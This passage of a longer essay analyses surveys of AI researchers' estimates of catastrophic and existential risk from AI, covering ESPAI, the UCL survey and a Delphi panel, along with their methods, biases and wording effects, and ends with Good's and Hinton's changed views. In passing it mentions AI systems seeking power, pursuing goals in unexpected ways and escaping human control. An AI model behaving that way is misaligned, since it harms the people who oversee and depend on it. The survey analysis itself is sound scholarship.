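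Suppose that five of ten researchers put the chance of disaster at 0% and the other five put it at 62%. Michie could have reported that half of them saw a substantial risk, while Müller and Bostrom would have reported an average of 31%. The apparent fall in worry would come entirely from summarizing the same answers differently.

The answers about timing are also hard to compare. At AI@50, 82% of respondents thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence or would never do it. A few years later, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do most jobs within about 30 to 40 years. Researchers might have become more confident in between, but simulating all of human intelligence is also a much harder test than doing most jobs. And 72 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from conferences on general AI, which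 were more likely to attract people who expected it soon.

These surveys cannot measure a change of opinion, because none of the organisers put the same question to the same kind of people more than once. Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows does not help, since he asked only about dates. Comparing groups within one survey is more reliable, because they answered the same question at about the same time. People at the general-AI conferences gave an existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited researchers did.

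## The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2016 to 2024

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts put almost the same questions to similar groups of AI researchers each time, which no earlier organiser had done. In each of the three surveys with published results, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines better than people at everything would turn out extremely badly for humanity.

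### How the survey works

Grace's team takes its invitation list from published papers, so it doesn't have to judge who counts as an expert. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, though in 2022 it used a random half of them because another survey team was using the other half. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people at those addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

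The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, though it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier waves, so recipients could have found out more. The team first tested whether payment raised the response rate by offering $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group was much more likely to respond, so the team then offered everyone $50 or an equivalent reward, such as a charitable donation, for about 16 minutes' work. It also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders.

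Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions. A respondent got four of the 39 tasks that AI might one day perform, for example, and one of three questions about human extinction. This kept the survey short and let the team test whether wording changed the answers, since randomly chosen groups should otherwise differ only by chance. It also means that most questions have far fewer than 2,778 answers. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, though some critics took the small numbers as a sign that people had skipped questions.

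For questions about timing, each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Someone might say that a machine had a 10% chance of managing a task within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 60. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged all the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. This "forecast" is therefore not a typical respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. When the team revised its code and data cleaning, its 2022 forecast moved from 2059 to 2060.

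### Three waves compared

The main timing question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents also had to assume that HLMI would exist one day and divide 100% probability among five long-run effects, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

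| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI by | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

The forecast for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the next 14 months, which included the release of ChatGPT. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and people who had published only at the added venues gave dates about three months apart, so the wider invitation list does not explain the jump.

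The steady 5% hides some movement. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. This would suggest that researchers became less worried in the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. But many more people gave up partway through in 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished, compared with 95% in 2023. Only 559 of the 738 people in the 2022 survey answered the question about long-run effects. If all the others would have put the risk below 10%, the true share for 2022 was

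(0.48 × 559) ÷ 738 = 36%,

and there was no fall to explain. Nobody knows what those people thought, so the apparent drop in worry is weak evidence.

Hope changed more clearly than fear. The median chance of an extremely good outcome was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both later waves.

### The extinction questions

The team also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions about extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment of humanity. The table gives the 2023 results for these questions and for the one about long-run effects. The means come from the January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues.

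| What the respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that HLMI has an "extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

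The answers about control are too high to be consistent with the others. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the respondents who read about control gave a median twice that of those who read only about "AI advances", and a mean 3.2 percentage points higher. If the two groups had held the same views, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. The first group may have given higher answers because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

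By contrast, the answers to the question about long-run effects were too low. An "extremely bad" outcome includes more than extinction or disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that the machines would exist, so their answers should have been at least as high as those about extinction or disempowerment. The mean was only 9%, perhaps because people who must divide 100% between five outcomes leave less for the worst one. These inconsistencies make it unwise to read much into the difference between 5% and 10%, but at least half the respondents to every version of the question gave the disaster a chance of 5% or more.

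In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. About one in ten respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace conceded that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction.

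### Nearer dangers and the pace of progress

In 2023 the team also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The shares who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern were highest for these five:

- false information, such as deepfakes: 86%
- manipulation of public opinion on a large scale: 79%
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%
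- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations: 73%
- worsening economic inequality: 71%

In most of these scenarios the danger comes from people using AI for their own ends. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals, the danger Norbert Wiener and Stuart Russell had described, came seventh when the team ranked the scenarios by "extreme" concern alone. This is consistent with the answers about extinction, because a person can think a disaster has a 5% chance and worry more about something that is almost certain to happen. The team did not ask whether respondents found a scenario concerning because it was likely or because it would be terrible.

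Respondents disagreed about speed. Asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, they answered as follows:

| Preferred rate | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

About 35% preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. These answers came half a year after the pause letter, but they don't measure support for it. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, and no real pause could guarantee that.

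Respondents agreed more about research on reducing the risks of AI. The share who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The team also summarised Russell's warning that an advanced AI might follow its instructions literally and still not do what people wanted. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, which suggests that many who shared Russell's concern agreed with Andrew Ng about the timing.

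When asked how far concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Some of them must have given a substantial chance of catastrophe themselves, so they didn't all think AI was safe. They may have been thinking of fears about power-hungry robots. Of eleven traits that AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to attain power was the only one the median respondent considered less likely than not. By contrast, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

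Opinion on I. J. Good's intelligence explosion was almost the same in all three waves. The median respondent gave "about even" odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But the median estimate of the chance of explosive progress within two years of HLMI was 20%.

### Every task and every occupation

Wording had its largest effect in the survey on the dates respondents predicted. Besides asking about HLMI, the team asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Both times, it told respondents to ignore jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

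In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines doing every task better than people was 2047, but the date for every occupation becoming automatable was 2116, 69 years later. Occupations are made up of tasks, so every occupation should become automatable no later than the day machines can do every task. A machine that does each of a surgeon's tasks better than people, from reading a scan to closing the wound, can do the surgeon's job. Earlier surveys had the same kind of gap, about 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

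Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they overlooked when asked about "every task". Some may also have estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite being told not to.

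A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. The team asked half the respondents how many years it would take before HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. A journalist could use the same survey to report that researchers expect machines to overtake people in about 2040, 2057 or 2116.

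The dates are therefore poor predictions, but comparing waves of the survey avoids much of the problem because the team repeated the same wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Researchers' expectations seem to have changed that year.

### Dietterich's objection and Grace's replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined a 2023 invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion, and that few respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

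He was right that the question about long-run effects depends on this assumption. Someone who considers HLMI impossible can't say so there, and a reporter who omits the assumption makes the answer sound more alarming than it was. But the three direct questions about extinction don't include it. Someone who thought HLMI impossible could have answered 0%, yet the mean answers were higher than on the long-run question. His broader complaint is harder to dismiss, because asking for the probability of extinction does suggest that it is worth estimating. To reduce this effect, the team asked half the respondents about dangers such as misinformation and inequality before mentioning extinction.

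Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. That is a fair criticism of the survey as a risk analysis, but Grace makes a more modest case for it. In the FAQ she wrote that people had often assumed nobody working in AI worried about existential risk, and that even researchers' uncertain guesses show this to be false. She thinks the figures are rough estimates and that a dedicated analysis of the dangers would be a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

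Dietterich's refusal also raises the possibility that unworried researchers didn't take the survey. Grace's best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Few people in the lowest category can have joined the survey to spread a warning, since they might not remember ever having thought about the subject. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it gave a median of 9%.

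This defence shows that committed worriers did not produce the 5%, but also that the figure depends heavily on people who may have formed their view while filling in the form. Such answers are good evidence that researchers don't rule out a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence of how likely one is.

Grace knew of a few people who had avoided the survey because of their opinions. In 2024 the team invited people who didn't want to take part to explain why, and only twelve did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research: calls to slow AI down, and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace guessed from this tiny poll that opinion might account for about 10% of refusals at most, and argued that the effect would be small.

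The 2023 figures let readers check that claim. Of the 15,681 people who received an invitation and did not respond, 10% is 1,568. Suppose all of them would have put an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and that everybody else resembled the respondents, 57.8% of whom put it at 5% or more. The share of the whole population at 5% or more would then be

(16,891 × 57.8%) ÷ 18,459 = 52.9%,

which is still a majority, so the median would not fall below 5%. Grace's claim holds, but without much room to spare. If 16% of the people who did not respond had been unworried objectors, the median would have dropped below 5%.

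The team also compared samples of respondents and nonrespondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to respond. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, twice the median for Europeans and North Americans, so correcting for Asia's lower response rate might have shown slightly more worry.

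Margaret Mitchell, the "Stochastic Parrots" co-author, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email asking her to do more work. She suspected that busy senior people were missing, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were in fact only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. But 59% of the highly cited researchers who did respond gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as the 58% for all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent at least twenty years in their current field. Mitchell also objected that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The survey results can't rule out that problem, since researchers who study present harms might well rank the dangers differently.

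Critics also objected to the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy, which supports effective altruism, helped fund it, and people in that movement have campaigned on existential risk. Grace replied that she had little reason to please anyone because funding for such work was easy to find, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. The funders' interests may help explain why the survey asks about extinction, but not why thousands of researchers with no connection to the funders answered as they did.

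Finally, people may write "5%" when they mean a tiny chance. In an experiment by other researchers, members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Grace replied that someone who meant 0.0001% would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by repeating the experiment with ESPAI's respondents.

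### The missing 2024 results

AI Impacts carried out a fourth wave in 2024 but had not published the results by early December 2026. When AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Three months later, she again promised them soon in her FAQ. She also defended releasing the 2023 results before a journal had accepted them, arguing that AI survey results are "much more interesting sooner than later". In March 2026 the creator of a betting question on the forecasting site Manifold, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), was still waiting for the 2024 results and planned to extend the question's deadline.

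Writers therefore still use the 2023 figures. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) gives 2047 as ESPAI's forecast for HLMI. It also warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, a bias that critics of the extinction questions rarely mention.

The 2023 figures describe what researchers thought in October of that year, seven months after GPT-4's release. AI has since reached at least one of the survey's milestones more than twenty years earlier than respondents had forecast. Views on how fast AI should advance may also have changed. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.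 In ESPAI's 2023 survey, 35% had preferred slower progress, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the difference does not measure how far opinion had moved.

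## Other surveys since 2019, and why their answers differ

Katja Grace's team asked AI researchers how likely a catastrophe was, and the median answer was 5%. In the summer of 2024, a group at University College London (UCL) asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only about 3% of those who answered named existential risk. The same researchers could have given both answers, since someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry most about something else.

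### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, suspected that a few powerful voices dominated the public debate, and wanted to know whether other researchers agreed with them. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had written papers in four AI-related categories of an online preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. The UCL list was much broader than ESPAI's, which covered only authors at leading AI venues. It also included people who used AI in other sciences and social scientists who studied it. Three-quarters of respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

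The survey ran in English only, for a month from 20 June 2024, and the organisers did not pay respondents. Most of the people they invited never started it.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the question about their main worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

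The UCL survey's published response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. ESPAI's 15% in 2023 is the right figure to compare it with, because Grace's team counted anyone who answered at least one question. But the UCL results come only from the 4.3% of those invited who finished the survey and ticked a consent box.

O'Donovan and his colleagues believe theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers. A large sample reduces random error, but it does nothing about non-response bias. Suppose the people who didn't answer the worry question would have named malicious use, the most common worry, as often as those who did (10.6%). For existential risk to draw level with it across everyone invited, the silent majority would have had to name existential risk about 11% of the time:

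(0.037 × 3.4%) + (0.963 × 10.9%) = 10.6%

That is more than three times the rate among those who answered. It is a large gap, though the survey can't rule it out.

The answers were also twenty months old by the time the UCL group published its paper in March 2026. Tech Brew (2025), a news site that covered the first results, pointed out that the researchers had replied before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

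### How the London team sorted the answers

Ananya Karanam did most of the sorting. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading thousands of answers and grouping them by hand, after trying software that did the job less well. The team settled on 51 categories and could put an answer in up to three. The largest were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control came to 4.0%, and existential risk to 3.4%.

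The percentages in the full list add up to about 137% because many answers mentioned more than one subject. One respondent, for example, complained about both energy use and "technocapitalist domination". So 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk, but some of those answers may have mentioned other subjects too.

The size of a category also depends on how finely the team divided the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues combined malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and reported that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. They did not combine the worries about advanced AI in the same way. Besides existential risk and alignment, these included superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and people losing their agency or sense of meaning (1.0%). Added together, the five categories come to 12%, or less if some answers fell into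 several of them. (One answer in the group about advanced systems reads, "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which is hardly a cry of alarm.)

On a generous count, worry about advanced AI could therefore be about as common as worry about malicious use. It would still be only half as common as worry about how people use AI in general, so the UCL group's main finding still holds. Karanam conceded that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group had written about control or alignment.

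The survey's other well-known number, 87%, also combines different answers. In Tech Brew's breakdown, it includes the 54% of researchers who thought AI had more benefits than risks and the 33% who thought the two were roughly equal. Another 9% saw more risks, so it is equally true that 42% thought the risks were at least as great as the benefits. The optimistic summary is fairer, because six times as many researchers saw more benefits as saw more risks. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 28% saw more risks than benefits.

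Someone who sees more benefits than risks may still think the risks are high. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%, and grouped them by their separate ratings of risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group, 40.9%, saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% were simply positive, and 9.5% were sceptical. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, similarly found that the 1,013 people it classed as AI experts were more optimistic than the public but shared its wish for more regulation.

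O'Donovan and colleagues also concluded from the list of worries that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and not as a potential superintelligence. That is hard to accept in full, because when they asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. The doubt remains even though they did not define AGI and some of the 51% may have had something modest in mind.

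Few of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment. The share was 5%, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Those who doubted it worried more about hype, which 10% of them mentioned.

### A first worry and a probability

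Researchers compare all the dangers that come to mind when they name a main worry, but consider only one event when they estimate its probability, so neither answer determines the other. Suppose a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% but worry most about disinformation, which they regard as certain. The median estimate is 5%, and nobody names extinction as the main worry. If instead three of them are sure AI will kill everyone and the other 97 think it impossible, 3% name extinction, but the median estimate is zero.

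People do this with ordinary risks too. A homeowner may put the chance of a serious fire at 1% but name the mortgage when a friend asks what worries them most about the house.

Extinction would be far worse than a house fire, though. A 5% chance of everyone dying means an expected loss of about 400 million lives. Anyone who believed that figure and ranked dangers by expected deaths would name extinction first, but very few of the UCL respondents did. Perhaps people worry about what is already happening, or what they might do something about. Or perhaps many of the researchers who write down 5% don't hold that belief very firmly. Some of ESPAI's respondents had hardly thought about the subject before, and they also gave 5%.

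O'Donovan and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. That is a reasonable complaint about how people quote the 5%. But their own question also hides disagreement about extinction, since a researcher who thinks it fairly likely and one who thinks it absurd can both write "misinformation".

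The best way to compare the two tasks is to give both to the same people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts, did something close to this. Late in 2025, its panel estimated how severe the harm from 24 risks would be over the next five years. The panel also chose the three risks that concerned them most.

The experts' ranking of risks by severity differed from their ranking by concern. The panel gave "dangerous capabilities", abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm, a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophe, the highest among the five risks it rated most severe. But only 21.6% of the experts put it among their top three concerns, fewer than chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the concentration of power (23.5%) or disinformation (22.1%). People relying too much on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth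 among concerns. Some of the difference comes from who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own area of expertise but chose their top concerns from all 24. Even so, a risk's rank among concerns may not match how likely experts think it is.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The Delphi study's figure of 21.5% for a catastrophe within five years covers much less severe outcomes than ESPAI's 5% for extinction. Its organisers counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Dario Amodei's swarm of agents would qualify through its financial losses alone. In forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, participants put the chance of one by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi figure is also a mean, not a median.

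The estimate also depended on what the panel assumed governments and companies would do. It was 21.5% if they took no extra precautions, and fell to 12% when the organisers asked the panel to assume "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. The organisers deliberately left those efforts vague, so one expert may have imagined voluntary guidelines and another a licensing law.

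Organisers can also ask whether a catastrophe is *plausible*, which respondents can answer without giving a number. In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. They asked whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, 36% agreed.

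The headline of Improve the News' *Survey* said that 36% of researchers "fear" such a catastrophe. Some of them may, but a person can think a catastrophe plausible at a one in a hundred chance without fearing it. Another person might not call it plausible below one in five. The 36% therefore can't be converted into a probability, and it isn't comparable with the 38% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

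People who agree that AI risks deserve concern may also think those risks are overstated. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks were "generally overstated". These percentages add up to 120, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

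A researcher can consistently think that newspapers exaggerate the danger and that colleagues should take precautions. An advocate of regulation could accurately quote the survey's 77%, and an opponent could accurately quote its 43%.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Field wanted to know why experts disagreed so much. He suspected that many had never come across the main arguments for worrying, so he asked how well they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Stephen Omohundro's chess robot and Stuart Russell's coffee robot. Only 21% of respondents said they knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

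People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Other gaps were wider. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

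Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But worrying about AI may also lead people to read about controlling it. Around ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a Cambridge fellowship in which Field took part. They knew the vocabulary from their work and were far more worried than the other respondents. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.3 on the statement about turning AI off, compared with 2.9 for academics. In a sample this small, ten such people can be enough to produce a modest correlation between familiarity and worry.

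Field also ran an experiment, which gives the theory little support. Each participant read a short, randomly chosen passage: Russell on the problem of controlling AI, part of Bill Joy's Wired essay, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants then rated the same statements again, and their opinions barely changed, whichever passage they had read. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for scepticism, Russell's explanation might have changed some minds.

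The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, though, because participants read for just five minutes and only 87 of them reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage.

Unfamiliarity can't explain all of the disagreement, because some people know the arguments and think they are wrong. Yann LeCun argued with Russell at length about instrumental convergence in 2019 and remained unconvinced. One of Field's respondents rejected arguments like Aschenbrenner's on the grounds that they extrapolate a trend without addressing whether something might stop it.

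### Who was on the list

Surveys that put similar questions to similar people get closer answers. In the autumn of 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that ESPAI used in 2016 and 2022, and received 524 replies, a response rate of 17%. As Field notes, the respondents gave even odds of human-level machines by 2060, almost exactly the date in ESPAI's first two waves. Their median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, somewhat lower than ESPAI's 5% but far below the figures from gatherings of worried people.

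Zhang and colleagues also found that their respondents overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to work on military logistics. A survey only about extinction would not capture this opinion, even though it is one of the firmest the profession has expressed.

In February 2026, 59 leaders of the AI safety movement answered a poll connected with a summit on existential security. Their median estimate of existential risk was 25%, five times the ESPAI median. People who think the risk is negligible rarely attend such summits, so the poll shows what the movement's leaders believe but not how many AI researchers agree with them.

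The subject of a conversation can have a similar effect. In the newsletter The Attack Surface, an interviewer reported that 20 of 25 people questioned about self-improving AI ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. In the UCL survey, 1.6% of answers mentioned the speed of AI development. The interviewees had been talking about automated research when they gave their ranking, while the UCL respondents had an empty box to fill in. Interviews like these are better for learning why people worry than for estimating how many do.

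In a survey by AAAI, which the UCL group also describes, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In Field's survey, only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce it. Half of the UCL respondents had called AGI inevitable, which can be consistent with these doubts if researchers expect somebody to invent a new approach. All three groups answered before the rapid advances of 2026, so their doubts about current methods may not have lasted.

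AAAI also reported that 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over directly pursuing AGI. Few people would favor an unacceptable profile, so the result does not measure how many of the 77% would give up any AGI research to reduce the risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel that had 339 experts when it started in 2025. Of these, 76 were computer scientists and 76 worked in the AI industry. The rest, more than half, were economists and policy specialists. The institute mostly asks about events that people can check later, and puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

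According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in the spring of 2026 gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster, whose main skill was forecasting, put the date at 2028, and the median member of the public put it at 2037. These dates don't measure worry, since a person who expects such an AI may look forward to it or dread it.

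### Should AI development slow down?

Questions about the pace of AI cause similar confusion. In the UCL survey, 29% agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and about four in ten disagreed, according to Tech Brew. Some of those who disagreed may have been content with the current speed rather than wanting a slowdown. When ESPAI offered the current speed as a separate answer, 27% chose it.

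Sandle reported in November 2026 that a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier AI. That would be a striking change if the respondents were authors at the main conferences, but unsurprising if they were attending a meeting of safety researchers. The figure should not be compared with ESPAI or the UCL survey until the survey it came from is named and its sample and response rate are known.

It also needs the separate totals for the two answers. If 50% wanted to slow down and 3% to stop, the majority's position would be close to Amodei's. If 5% wanted to slow down and 48% to stop, the majority would be closer to the people who signed the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. In both cases, a headline could say that more than half favoured slowing or stopping.

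## Researchers who changed their minds, and those who did not

Surveys question a new group of AI researchers each time, so they can't show anyone changing an opinion. Dated statements by the same person can. A change of mind about AI may concern how soon machines will surpass people or how dangerous they will be when they do, and news reports often mix up the two. For any deadline,

chance of disaster = chance that such machines exist by then × chance of disaster if they do.

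Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that such machines will arrive within 20 years, and a 20% chance that they will cause a disaster if they do. The overall risk is then 2%. If seeing a new chatbot leads her to raise the first estimate to 80%, the overall risk rises to 16%, even though she thinks the machines are no more dangerous than before.

### Good's reversal

I. J. Good changed his mind about the danger. In 1965 he had written that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that one would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. He kept thinking about how to make such machines safe, and *History of AI Risk Thought*, by pedrochaves, mentions a 1982 piece he wrote on designing ethics for machines.

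In 1998, aged 81, Good wrote a short third-person autobiography for a computing award. He quoted his sentence about survival and added that he "now suspects" the word should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover, and he compared people to lemmings. The film-maker James Barrat published the passage in his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, four years after Good died.

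Good's reason was about rival countries, not anything he had learned about machines. The century was nearly over and no one had built an ultraintelligent machine, but the delay evidently hadn't reassured him. The passage is only a few sentences long and doesn't explain why the machines would want to take over.

### Hinton

Long before he left Google, Geoffrey Hinton doubted that people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. In November 2015 The New Yorker described a conversation between Hinton and Nick Bostrom at a scientific meeting in London. Hinton said he did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He also told the magazine's reporter that less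 intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, apart from babies, who control their mothers.

On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. He said he no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Two days later he wrote on X that his estimate was now 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He had changed his mind mainly about the date. In 2015 he could regard the loss of control as a problem for a later generation, but under his new estimate it could affect his own children.

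His reason came partly from studying whether neural networks could run on analogue hardware, which, like the brain, uses much less power. The work convinced him that he had underrated an advantage of digital machines, which is that identical copies of a network can share what they learn. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. A company can run thousands of copies, give each one different text, work out how each would adjust its weights, and apply the average adjustment to every copy, so that they all learn from all of the text. People can't share connection strengths this way because no two brains have the same wiring, so a teacher has to pass on knowledge by talking.

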